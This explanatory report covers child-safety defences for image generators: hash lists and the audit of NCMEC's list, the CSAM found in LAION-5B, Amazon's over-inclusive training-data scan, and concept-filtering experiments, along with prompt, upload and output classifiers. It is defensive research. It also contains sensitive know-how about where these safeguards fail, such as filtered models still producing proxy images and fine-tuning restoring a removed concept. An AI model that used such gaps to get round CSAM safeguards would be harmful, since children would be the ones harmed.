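Two other services let people shown in intimate images submit hashes themselves. NCMEC's Take It Down, which is separate from the US law of the same name, is for images taken before the person turned 18. StopNCII, run by the UK charity SWGfL, is for adults. Both calculate the hash on the user's own device, so nobody at the service has to see the image. Take It Down received over 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering more than 273,000 images and videos. It accepts both real and AI-generated images, so teenagers can use it when classmates have made sexual fakes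 of them. But they need a copy of the fake to hash, and may only have heard that one exists.

| Scheme | What participants share | Who can join | Who checks entries | Size or membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC's CSAM list | Hashes of CSAM | Online companies and some other organisations | Three NCMEC reviewers | 12.1 million hashes, 78 companies |
| NCMEC's industry list | Hashes from companies | Mainly online companies | The contributing company | About 4 million hashes, 38 companies (end of 2023) |
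| IWF Hash List | Hashes with severity and other labels | IWF members | IWF assessors and quality reviewers | 3.2 million hashes, 54 subscribers |
| Lantern | Accounts, web addresses and behaviour | Qualifying technology and financial companies | Each company that receives a signal | Nearly 1 million signals in 2025, 31 companies |
| GIFCT | Hashes of terrorist content | Technology companies that meet its criteria | Member companies | Seven new members in 2025 |
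| Take It Down | Hashes of intimate images of under-18s | Platforms that volunteer | Platforms, after a match | 273,000 files submitted in 2025 |
| StopNCII | Hashes of adults' intimate images | Platforms that volunteer | Platforms, after a match | Members include TikTok |

Several leading AI companies have joined at least one scheme. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have seats on the Tech Coalition's board, Anthropic is a member, and Stability AI and NVIDIA joined in 2025. Anthropic and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, were among the seven companies that joined GIFCT that year, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Membership alone is weak evidence of what a company scans. Only 22 of the 57 Tech Coalition members surveyed matched files against the IWF's lists.

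### What a list of AI-generated images can do

OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for software developers notes that NCMEC offers companies a separate hash list for AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM between 2023 and the end of 2025. The list may not include all of them, but the number gives some idea of how large it could be.

Like other hash lists, this one is used to find copies of listed images, both in uploads and in training data. It is most useful for images that spread widely, such as a fake of a known victim that offenders trade for years, and it doesn't help with images that their makers never share.

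A hash list cannot stop newly generated images, however quickly reviewers work. The harm it prevents therefore depends on how often people share the same generated image, and hotlines do not usually publish that figure.

A separate list for AI-generated images also lets a company treat those matches differently. A match with a photograph may lead police to a child who is being abused now, whereas an entirely synthetic picture may have no such child behind it. But experts cannot always tell the two apart, and wrongly labelling a photograph as AI-generated could delay a rescue. It is safer to give investigators the label as one piece of information than to use it as a reason to give a report low priority.

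### What else AI companies can share

AI companies often have information about a generated image that a social network lacks, including the prompt, the account, any picture the user uploaded, and the model that produced the result. A Tech Coalition working group that included leading AI companies has written a template for reporting AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC, with the prompts and outputs included in the report. A second template covers images that developers produce by accident while testing their safeguards. It identifies the report as the result of a test, with no ordinary suspect or victim, so that police do not search for one.

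The coalition plans a third template for suspected CSAM in training data. Reports to NCMEC in 2025 show the need for it. Of the 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI, Amazon AI Services submitted more than 1.1 million after finding suspected CSAM in training datasets, but these lacked information that could help identify an offender or victim. NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved in early 2026.

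Companies use these templates to send information to NCMEC, but AI companies can't use them to warn each other. Developers could use shared prompts to test text classifiers and recognise new coded language, but full prompts may contain children's names or other personal details, and might help offenders if they leaked. The IWF's keyword list is a more limited form of sharing. IWF analysts collect terms and codes that offenders use, and test additions every month before members receive them, according to IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*. Keywords can't capture a request whose meaning depends on a whole conversation, but they are much easier to share safely.

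Some model hosts also use hashes of abusive model files. A cryptographic hash works reasonably well here because people often pass on a downloaded model without changing it. Verifying an entry is harder than for a photograph, since an analyst cannot see what a LoRA does by opening the file. The analyst has to rely on its name, description and sample images, or on technical tests of the file. A shared list would therefore need its own standard of proof, so that a lawful model is not removed everywhere because one host wrongly suspected it.

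Account signals are probably the most useful signals to share, because they remain relevant when a user makes a new image. If a company bans someone for trying to generate CSAM, that person can currently open an account with a competitor. Companies can warn each other through Lantern, whose rules already allow them to share accounts and patterns of behaviour. But a mistaken warning about a person can do more damage than a wrong image hash, especially if the user was a researcher or a victim describing their own abuse.

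### Opaque lists and the audit of NCMEC

Nobody can tell from a hash what the picture shows, and the public cannot inspect the originals, so companies and their users must trust the organisation that made the list. In response, NCMEC commissioned what it calls the first independent audit of any CSAM hash list. Concentrix (2024), a company that moderates content for large businesses, reviewed all 538,922 unique images and videos on NCMEC's list in late 2023. Two moderators independently compared each item with the US legal definition.

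They raised 59 exceptions, about one in 9,100. Fifty items did not meet the definition, five were cartoons or anime, two were damaged videos, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was an adult or a child. NCMEC removed all 59 from the list within five business days.

This is good evidence that obvious mistakes are rare, but weaker evidence about borderline cases, because the moderators knew that every item was already on the list. The Dutch test suggests that reviewers agree more when they can see an earlier decision. The moderators also had little time for each item. Nine of them made almost 1.1 million reviews in eight weeks, spending 40–65% of their working time on the task. Assuming eight-hour days, they averaged about four to six seconds per item, and 60% of the items were videos. A reviewer can recognise clear abuse that quickly, but can hardly judge whether someone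 of uncertain age is a child.

Concentrix donated the work, worth $300,000, and used NCMEC's review system, according to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024). A stronger test would mix in lawful images that earlier reviewers had rejected, without telling the moderators which were which. It would also have to check for CSAM that NCMEC had wrongly left off the list, since an audit of listed items finds only those that were wrongly added.

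In its own audit in 2023, NCMEC found many omissions from its CSAM list. It moved about 75,000 hashes, about a fifth of its list of exploitative images, to the CSAM list. Until then, companies that used only the CSAM list would have missed those images.

### Differing laws, spreading errors and wider scope

Countries define CSAM differently, especially for drawings, older teenagers and suggestive poses. Interpol's "baseline" standard avoids most of these disputes by covering only clearly sexual material involving real children who appear to be under 13. The IWF labels its entries so that members can choose those that meet the baseline or fit the law in the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Its list includes 8,988 non-photographic items that are illegal in the UK but not in many other countries. A US service that ignored the labels and applied the whole list would also block some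 images that may be lawful there.

Sharing hash lists also spreads mistakes. If a hotline lists an innocent picture, every company that downloads the hash may flag it, along with edited copies if the hash is perceptual. The damage depends largely on how common the picture is. A wrongly listed private photograph might never match anything, while a popular meme could expose thousands of people to suspicion. Hotlines can correct the central list quickly, but the correction helps only when companies update their copies. A moderator can catch the mistake earlier by looking at the matched picture before the company reports anyone. Sexton (2026), the IWF's chief technology officer, writes in *Separating fact from fiction* that people need effective ways to challenge false positives.

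Hash-matching software works equally well with any list, and critics also worry that governments or companies will use it to look for material other than CSAM. Sexton replies that it cannot be used for mass surveillance, because it only checks whether a number is on a list. That is true if the list contains only CSAM. Preventing other uses therefore depends on who controls the entries, whether outsiders can audit them, and whether companies can refuse additions.

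The scope of hash lists has already widened within child protection. In October 2025 the IWF began grading "exploitative" images, which fall short of the UK's criminal threshold but sexualise a child or are linked to known exploitation. It put more than 72,000 images in this category in just over two months and plans to share the information with companies. Victims have good reason to want these pictures removed, because offenders often trade them together with images of abuse. But some are lawful pictures that became exploitative only because of where they circulated, and the same picture may also be in a family's photo album. Keeping these hashes on a separate list, as NCMEC does, lets a company review a match without treating the user as someone who shared CSAM.

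Lantern raises a similar concern about unproven suspicions. In 2025 its signals contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. That is about eight actions for every 100 signals shared. Many of the signals that led to no action may have concerned people without an account on another company's platform, or may have contained too little information to act on. As its main safeguard, the coalition requires each company to assess a signal and investigate before acting. BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's effects on human rights, also recommended quality checks on the signals, an advisory board and, as Lantern matures, outside audits and access for researchers.

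## Scanning and filtering training data

Developers train image generators on pictures from the web, often billions of them, and people look at only a tiny fraction of them. The best-documented example is LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION built from a broad crawl of the web. It contains 5.8 billion links to images, each with a caption and a few automatic scores. To train a model on it, developers have to download the images from the original websites. Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators that anyone can download, was trained on parts of LAION-5B.

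### The discovery in LAION-5B

In September 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching LAION-5B for CSAM after an outside party raised concerns. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined perceptual hashes, cryptographic hashes, classifiers and a search for similar images. An interview by Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, gives the order of the steps.

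Microsoft's PhotoDNA service accepted about five images a second by default, so hashing all 5.8 billion images would have taken about 37 years. Thiel's team therefore had to choose which images to check first. LAION had already run a classifier that gave each image an "unsafe" score between 0 and 1, mainly for sexual content. The team started with high-scoring images and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched and hashed the pictures, so the researchers never downloaded or saw them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view child sexual abuse material, then checked the matches.

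Each image had a numerical description of its subject, and images with similar subjects have similar numbers. The team searched for the nearest neighbours of confirmed matches, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. It ran candidates that PhotoDNA didn't recognise through a classifier from Thorn, a US child-safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian Centre. The team also compared NCMEC's cryptographic hashes with those in the dataset's metadata, which required no downloads. The neighbour search and classifier scores raised the proportion of CSAM among the images to be checked, and the team relied on hash matches and the Canadian Centre's analysts to confirm which images were CSAM.

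The team found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The true number was probably higher. About 30% of the links the team tried no longer worked, and Thiel expected links to abuse images to go dead faster than others. His "gut feeling" was that the dataset contained two to five times what he had found. A model could still have learned from an image whose link is now dead if its developer downloaded the image earlier.

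LAION had tried to keep such images out by comparing each picture with a set of unwanted keywords, but Thiel told Hendrix that some of the keywords were poorly chosen. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that image models represent poorly. LAION had not used hash lists from child-safety organisations. These would certainly have caught many of the images, but Thiel's view that they would have removed all known CSAM during the crawl is too optimistic, because even PhotoDNA can miss many edited copies.

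Some of the images came from large social networks that already scanned uploads. Thiel suspected that users had posted them before the scanning began, or before a hotline had added the images' hashes to a list. A platform that scans only at upload will miss both groups unless it also scans its old files. A developer who scans a dataset once and keeps using it for years will likewise miss images whose hashes are added later.

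### The cleaned dataset

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. If it had removed only the links to CSAM, anyone could have identified them by comparing the old version with the corrected one. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which links led to CSAM.

To find the links, LAION (2024) used 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian Centre, plus 3,114 from Thiel. It compared them with hashes it had computed for its images in early 2023, so its staff did not have to open any links. Thiel's hashes produced 1,714 matches, the Canadian Centre's 1,129 and the IWF's 18. After removing overlaps, LAION had 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million.

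LAION published the result, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 in two versions. The first also leaves out images with an unsafe score above 0.95 if a keyword filter flags their text, which removed 65 million links, or 1.1% of the original. The second lowers the cut-off to 0.45 to exclude most adult sexual content and removed 176 million links, or 3.0%.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound for links to CSAM that its partners knew about, and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. Many of the links were probably dead, so fewer may have led to an image. But LAION matched cryptographic hashes, so it could not find novel material or copies that a website had resized or compressed. The number is therefore an upper bound only for working links to exact copies of listed images, and it doesn't rule out Thiel's higher guess.

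Releasing the new version also didn't remove old copies of the dataset from other people's computers or change the models already trained on them. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, and that probably thousands of them were derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone.

### Amazon's scan in 2025

Amazon checked its training data before using it, as Thiel and LAION had recommended. It says it scanned "billions" of images and videos from the public web in 2025, and that its detector flagged 1,098,047 of them. Amazon removed all of these from its training data and reported them to NCMEC as suspected CSAM. These are the roughly 1.1 million reports mentioned in the previous section, which many people took as a count of abuse images.

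Human reviewers later found that 99.60% of the flags were false positives. They verified 4,376 items as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. That left 26,500 reports of confirmed CSAM for the year across all Amazon services, so retracted reports outnumbered valid ones by 41 to 1.

The detector's precision was therefore 0.4%, or about one correct flag in 250. Amazon had chosen a loose setting on purpose. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that, before the retraction, Amazon described its threshold as "over-inclusive" and said it produced a high percentage of false positives.

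Even so, the detector wrongly flagged only a tiny share of what it scanned. Amazon has not published the exact number of items, but dividing the 1,093,671 false flags by two billion and by ten billion gives an idea of the range:

| | 2 billion items scanned | 10 billion items scanned |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.055%, or 1 in 1,800 | 0.011%, or 1 in 9,100 |
| Verified CSAM among all items | 1 in 457,000 | 1 in 2.3 million |
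| False positive rate for 50% precision | 0.00022% | 0.000044% |
| Precision | 0.4% | 0.4% |

In either case, the detector passed more than 99.9% of harmless items. To reach 50% precision while finding the same 4,376 items, it would have needed a false positive rate 250 times lower. If Amazon scanned ten billion items, verified CSAM was about as rare in its data as hash matches were in LAION-5B.

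Amazon says it scans training data for known CSAM, which suggests hash matching, but it has not named the software or the threshold. A perceptual hash could easily produce this many errors. The earlier estimate for PhotoDNA on face photographs, with ten million listed hashes and a threshold of 150, was also about 0.05%.

People checked only the flagged items, so the 4,376 they verified are a minimum. It is unclear how many of these Amazon found only because its threshold was so loose. Amazon could clarify this by publishing how many would also have matched at a stricter threshold. If nearly all would have, the loose threshold added a million false flags but few verified items.

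### When over-removal is cheap

If the mistakes affect only the training data, even a million may be acceptable, because nobody comes under suspicion when a developer leaves a picture out. If Amazon scanned two billion items, it lost about 0.055% of them, far less than developers routinely discard because an image is too small or its caption is poor. LAION accepted a much larger loss when it removed 65 million links, about 29,000 for every hash match.

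A false report does more harm than a mistaken removal, since NCMEC has to process it and, if it names a user, police may investigate an innocent person. Developers can avoid much of this harm by removing everything above a loose threshold but having someone check each flagged item before reporting it. Checking each of Amazon's flags once would take about 1,500 hours at five seconds per item, roughly the pace of the moderators who audited NCMEC's list. That is manageable for a company of Amazon's size, though unpleasant for the reviewers, and Amazon eventually did the review anyway. Amazon says it improved its detection in 2026 and substantially reduced the false positive rate.

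Over-removal matters more if the mistakes fall mainly on one kind of picture. A CSAM classifier might often misjudge medical photographs or pictures of babies in the bath and children on beaches. Removing a million random pictures from a collection of billions would hardly change a model trained on it, but removing most of the collection's beach photographs of children would. Amazon has not said what its false positives showed.

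A bill in the US Congress would encourage more developers to scan their data. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act on 22 July 2025 (Senator John Cornyn's office, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2025). It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary best practices for finding known CSAM in training data, support research, and give limited legal protection to companies that follow the practices and handle CSAM by accident. In July 2026 the bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*), and BillTrack50's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* shows no progress since the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

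The best practices would cover only known CSAM. Removing it is worthwhile for the victims' sake, whatever the effect on the model. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, warned that repeated copies of an image can reinforce what a model has learned about a particular victim. But the report also said that the CSAM in LAION-5B probably had not drastically changed what models could produce, because models can combine the concepts of sexual activity and children without it.

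### Concept fusion

Kale and colleagues call this ability to combine separately learned concepts "concept fusion". In a 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, Thorn lists it among the reasons Stable Diffusion 1.5 is especially risky. The model learned from sexual images of adults, harmless images of minors, and some actual CSAM.

Kale and colleagues tested whether fusion needs any examples of the combination, using two harmless attributes from the CelebA portraits, blonde hair and eyeglasses. They trained small image generators on 4,000 pictures of blonde people without glasses and up to 4,000 pictures of people with glasses who were not blonde. The models could generate a blonde person with glasses even though no training picture showed that combination.

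With 750 pictures of glasses, about 0.1% of the generated images showed the combination. With 1,000, the share rose to 1.5%. Given this sharp rise, it might seem that developers could prevent fusion by cutting the number of examples of one of the two concepts below the level at which fusion begins.

A second test, with black hair instead of blonde, makes this less promising. Kale and colleagues used a generation method that brings out the combination more strongly. With only 64 pictures of glasses, about 9% of the generated images showed both attributes, and with 250 pictures, 27% did. The first test measured how often the combination appears without steering, while the second came closer to measuring what the model can do. A developer who counts only accidental results could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

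It is unclear how these numbers carry over to commercial generators. The test models produced portraits of 128 × 128 pixels, and a larger model might need more or fewer examples. If the limit were a fixed number of images, filtering a web-scale dataset would be extremely hard. Suppose 7% of two billion images show a child. A filter with 94% recall would miss more than eight million of them, and missing only 1,000 would require recall of about 99.9993%.

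### Filtering out images of children

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of filtering with a more realistic generator. It first compared more than 20 ways to detect children in captioned images, counting anyone under 18 as a child, including in drawings and pictures that show only part of the body.

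The detectors were tested on two hand-labelled image collections. One had about 10,000 images from CC3M, a public dataset with carefully edited captions. The other had about 2,000 from LAION-Face, a part of LAION's data that contains pictures with faces. The table shows the methods with the highest recall for each type of input.

| Test set | What the detector used | Method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
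|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | DeepSeek-V3, a language model | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| CC3M | Image | LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M | Both | LLaVA plus a keyword list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face | Image | Amazon Rekognition, a face analysis service | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
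| LAION-Face | Both | Rekognition plus DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

Captions helped because they sometimes mention a child whom the image detector missed. But many captions don't mention children, and searching CC3M captions for the word "child" or "children" found only about 11% of the images sought. Searching for a list of 556 terms found many more, but also produced many false positives. The software also matched terms inside longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

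For the training experiment, Creţu and colleagues used LLaVA plus the long keyword list on both datasets, because the best method for LAION-Face would have been too slow and expensive. The filter found about 94% of the images of children in CC3M and 87% of those in LAION-Face, and removed about 27% of all images from each dataset. Based on the researchers' estimates of how many images show children, roughly three quarters of the images removed from CC3M and 60% of those removed from LAION-Face showed no child. About 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face.

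Newer vision models may well do better than LLaVA, which is old by now, but they would have to do so with very little computation per image. Even LLaVA, a fairly small model, took nine days on eight powerful graphics processors to process the 34 million images of LAION-Face, and commercial developers use datasets many times larger.

### What the filtered models could still produce

Creţu and colleagues then trained generators with the same design as early Stable Diffusion models on the filtered and unfiltered datasets. Researchers cannot legally test a model by generating CSAM, so the team used a child wearing glasses as a proxy. "Child" was the concept the filter was meant to remove, and glasses stood in for sexual content. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

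The filter made such pictures less common but did not prevent them. The researchers measured the difficulty as the number of pictures, *n*, that a user must generate to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If each picture succeeds with probability *r*, *n* is the smallest number for which

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ 0.95

The filtered CC3M model needed 12 pictures (a success rate of roughly 23% per picture) and the filtered LAION-Face model needed nine (roughly 30%), only a few more than the unfiltered models. The model with more training data was easier to misuse, so the researchers expect filtering to work even less well at commercial scale.

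The filter had a larger effect on age. Raters judged the children to be about 15 on average in pictures from the filtered models and seven or eight in pictures from the unfiltered ones. A picture counted as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child with glasses, and a figure who looks 15 can easily pass for a young adult. The filter may therefore have protected younger children better than the small number of attempts suggests. That would be a benefit, although a picture of a 15-year-old can also be CSAM.

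Creţu and colleagues also simulated a perfect filter by prompting an existing Stable Diffusion model for a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training. None of the prompts produced the character. Complete removal may therefore work while the developer controls the model. However, further training can restore a missing concept, so filtering gives no lasting protection once anyone can download the model.

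### What a proxy can show

The two glasses experiments support different conclusions. Kale and colleagues removed every example of the combination, so their result shows that fusion can happen without one. The filter used by Creţu and colleagues missed some children, some of whom may have been wearing glasses, so the models could have learned the combination directly. Their result is better evidence of how filtering performs in practice, since a filter for real datasets would also miss some images.

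Neither experiment can measure how easily a model would produce CSAM. Glasses cover a small part of the face, and many ordinary portraits include them. Sexual content involves the whole body and often several people, which may be harder for a model to combine with what it knows about children. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy leaves out body poses and pictures without faces. The figure of 12 attempts therefore applies to glasses, and the number for CSAM could be much higher or lower.

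A proxy is more useful for finding weak defences than for certifying good ones. If a filter fails to block a harmless combination, its developer has no good reason to trust it with a dangerous one. But a filter that passes might still miss the real combination, or prompts that the tests did not cover. Several different proxies, including changes to a person's pose and clothing, would give better evidence than glasses alone. Police or hotlines could in principle check whether proxy results predict the real risk, but according to Kale and colleagues, hotlines may not generate CSAM for such a test either.

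### Choosing what to remove

To prevent a model from fusing the two concepts, developers have to remove at least one of them almost completely from the training data. The most extreme option is to remove all images of people, which leaves a generator few customers would want. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier project, GLIDE, whose developers did this and then could not get the model to draw a person.

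Removing only images of children leaves a more useful model, but that model still cannot properly illustrate a school book or a family scene. The removal also affects subjects that often appear with children. In tests by Creţu and colleagues, the filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and both filtered models drew older mothers. A filter with fewer false positives removed some of these side effects but caused others, so wrongly removed images were not the only cause. Standard measures of image quality mostly did not change significantly, so a developer who relied on them might miss these effects.

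Filtering out adult sexual content usually removes less of a general-purpose generator's training data than filtering out images of children. LAION's stricter version lost 3.0% of its links, whereas even a perfect child filter would have removed about 7% of CC3M. LAION also found that most of its CSAM matches had unsafe scores above 0.99, so a filter for sexual content would probably remove much of the CSAM that is not on hash lists. This pattern may be somewhat exaggerated, because Thiel, who supplied many of the hashes, started his search among high-scoring images.

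Filtering out sexually explicit content is difficult because "sexually explicit" is harder to define than "under 18", and a strict filter may also remove art, health information and medical pictures. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left images with high unsafe scores out of the training data, but other researchers still got explicit pictures from the model. None of the experiments described here measured how much sexual content a filter must remove to stop a model from combining it with children. The case for this option therefore depends more on its lower cost than on proof that it works.

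For most developers, removing adult content still seems the better choice, since users of a general image generator have many legitimate reasons to draw children and few to draw explicit sex. The choice is different for a model meant to produce adult content. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a responsible-technology non-profit, recommend removing children from any dataset that includes such content, as Creţu and colleagues note. The side effects matter less for such a model, because its users do not need it to draw things like playgrounds.

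## Classifiers for prompts, uploads and outputs

Filtering the training data does not reliably stop a model from producing CSAM, so developers also check what users put into the finished model and what it produces. Hash matching can detect known images that users upload, but the other checks require classifiers.

### From image to score to action

Thorn compares a classifier to an email spam filter, which learns from messages that people have already sorted and then predicts whether a new one is spam. An image classifier starts with the brightness and colour of each pixel. The layers of a neural network turn these values into a list of numbers called features, which describe textures and edges at first and whole objects or scenes later. The last step multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

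score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−sum</sup>)

A toy classifier for dogs might have only three features, fur (weight 3), floppy ears (weight 2) and wheels (weight −4), and a constant of −3. A photograph of a spaniel has the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0, which gives a sum of 1.3 and a score of 0.79. A stuffed dog on wheels has the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which gives a sum of −1.5 and a score of 0.18. Real features rarely have such clear meanings. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them until most labelled examples of the category score high and most other examples score low.

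A text classifier does the same with pieces of words. Its features depend on the surrounding text, so it can learn to distinguish "shoot" in a request for a school portrait from "shoot" in a threat.

A classifier's score can be read as a probability only for the mix of examples used to calibrate it. Suppose half of those examples belonged to the category, and nine in ten of those scoring 0.9 did. On a service where one item in 10,000 belongs to the category, about one in 1,100 items scoring 0.9 would belong to it.

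A developer then has to decide which scores lead to which action. The table shows three cut-offs for a hypothetical output classifier on a service where 100 of every million generated images are CSAM. The sums for CSAM and for harmless images are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width, with centres four standard deviations apart.

| Cut-off | CSAM caught | CSAM missed | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
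|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 22,700 | 0.4% |
| Middle | 84 | 16 | 1,350 | 6% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 32 | 61% |

The developer can use more than one cut-off. Withholding every picture that scores above the low cut-off would block about 2% of harmless pictures and frustrate some users, but it would not involve accusing anyone. Suspending an account needs much stronger evidence, such as a score above the high cut-off and a person's confirmation. OpenAI's guidance for software developers lists blocking, human review, action against the account and added friction for repeated misuse as possible responses to a flag.

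Some vendors let customers choose a target precision instead of a raw score cutoff. Thorn's *Expert-backed solutions for CSE text and CSAM detection* describes "setting a precision level" for its image classifier. A customer who selects 90% still has to check a sample of flagged images to find out what precision the classifier achieves on the customer's service.

### Checking the prompt

NCMEC's *Briefly*, a position paper on generative AI, recommends text classifiers that block prompts intended to produce exploitative content, and image classifiers that block such content in the output. A prompt check takes little compute and can stop an abusive image before the model generates it. It can also detect failed attempts that an output check would miss, such as when a user repeatedly asks for CSAM but the model produces only landscapes.

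The main weakness of a prompt classifier is that it has to predict a picture from words. A generator may add sexual details that nobody asked for, especially if its training data included a lot of pornography. The meaning of a prompt can also depend on earlier messages. A request to make the person in a picture younger is harmless for a portrait of a grandmother but not for a sexual image, so the classifier needs the conversation as well as the latest prompt.

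Developers also lack realistic examples of harmful prompts. Kale and colleagues point out that prompts written by red teams, the testers who try to make a model behave harmfully, may not resemble what offenders write. A classifier can therefore do well on a developer's own test and still miss many requests from real offenders.

OpenAI offers developers a standalone moderation model, omni-moderation-latest, which scores text and images for several kinds of harmful content. Its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, so the model does not check generated images for such content. OpenAI warns that the model is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

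Customers ran 318.5 million lines of text through Thorn's text classifier in 2025, and it flagged 1.3 million of them, or one in 245, as suspected child exploitation, according to Thorn's *Safer Impact Report 2026* (2026). These vendor figures do not separate AI prompts from other messages or show how many flags were correct. At most about a quarter of the flags could be correct if one line in 1,000 was truly exploitative, and at most about 2.5% if one in 10,000 was.

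### Checking the upload

Many generators accept a picture along with the prompt, either to edit it or to use it as a reference for a new one. Some users upload existing CSAM for these purposes. NCMEC cites such uploads, along with text prompts and finished images, as one reason its reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. More companies were also reporting, so the rise does not measure how much abuse increased.

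A developer can match uploads against hash lists first, then run a classifier for novel CSAM on the rest. Of the three checks, only the upload check can discover abuse that took place before the user came to the service, including abuse of a child nobody has yet identified, because the prompt might be innocuous and the output might be cropped or altered beyond recognition.

The upload check won't flag an ordinary photograph that a user wants to turn into a sexual image, because the photograph itself is harmless. But if the check includes an age estimator, and it finds that the person may be under 18, the service can refuse any edit that removes clothing or adds sexual content, even if it allows such edits for fictional adults. A classifier that processes the picture and instruction together can make the same decision in one step, but its developer needs training examples of harmful combinations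 of the two as well as harmful pictures.

### Checking the output

An output classifier checks the finished image, so it can catch an abusive image that resulted from a vague prompt, a misunderstood conversation or unexpected model behavior. It is also the last chance to block the image before the user receives it.

By the time a classifier checks a finished picture, the service has paid to generate it and holds it on its own computers. Kale and colleagues suggest research into checks that run while a diffusion model is still removing noise, so that an abusive image never fully forms. Judging a blurred, intermediate image is presumably harder than judging a sharp one.

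Video makes false alarms harder to control. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames, and the errors are independent, 21% of harmless clips of that length will contain at least one flagged frame. The real share would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to produce the same errors, but a developer would still do better to require several flagged frames or use a classifier trained on whole clips.

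Using several checks helps most when they fail on different requests. Suppose a prompt classifier misses 20% of harmful requests and an output classifier misses 10% of harmful pictures. If the errors are independent, 2% get past both. If the output classifier fails only on requests that the prompt classifier also missed, 10% get past both. The real rate is probably in between, because a request about someone of uncertain age tends to be difficult for both classifiers.

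If each such request has a 2% chance of success, someone who makes ten has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. Restricting an account after its first few blocked requests can therefore prevent more harm than a small improvement in either classifier.

### One classifier or two

There are two main ways to build an image classifier for novel CSAM. An organisation with lawful access to verified CSAM can train a single classifier on it. Thorn says it trained its CSAM classifier partly on data from the CyberTipline. Developers without such access can combine a detector for sexual content with an estimator of apparent age, and flag any picture that appears to be both sexual and of a minor. They can train the sexual-content detector on adult pornography and the age estimator on ordinary portraits.

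The combined design is easier to build and to test, but its errors follow a pattern that a single accuracy figure hides. In the tests by Creţu and colleagues described in the previous section, Amazon Rekognition found 86.1% of the images of children in LAION-Face and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the others. Suppose a developer pairs it with a sexual-content detector that has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, the pair would flag these shares of four kinds of picture:

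| Picture | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Sexual image of a child | 82% |
| Sexual image of an adult | 6.7% |
| Ordinary image of a child | 0.9% |
| Ordinary image of an adult | 0.07% |

On a general service, most pictures are of the last kind and false alarms are rare. On a service for adult content, almost every picture sets off the sexual-content detector, so an error by the age estimator is enough to cause a false alarm. Ordinary pictures of children are about twelve times as likely to be flagged as ordinary pictures of adults, and the ratio would be higher for bath and beach photographs.

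The independence assumption is generous. Rekognition analyses faces, and many abusive images don't show one clearly. A detector trained on adult pornography may also overlook a sexualised pose in which the child is dressed, although Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) notes that CSAM need not show sexual activity. A harmless picture can also contain both a child and a nude adult figure, such as a photograph of a family in front of a statue. A classifier trained on verified CSAM can learn from the whole scene and should do better in all these cases, but we don't know how much better because hardly anyone can test both designs on the same material.

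### Age near 18

Age estimation works well for young children but poorly for people near the legal cut-off. The following table shows how often a hypothetical estimator would put a person below the cut-off if its errors were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three years.

| True age | Cut-off at 18 | Cut-off at 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 84% | 99.6% |
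| 17 | 63% | 98% |
| 20 | 25% | 84% |
| 25 | 1% | 25% |
| 30 | under 0.01% | 1% |

With the cut-off at 18, the estimator classifies more than a third of 17-year-olds as adults. Adding a five-year margin prevents most of these errors, but the estimator then treats five out of six 20-year-olds as possible children. Better software would narrow the range of uncertain ages but could not eliminate it, because people of the same age look different. Errors may also be larger for some groups, for instance if the training portraits came mostly from one part of the world.

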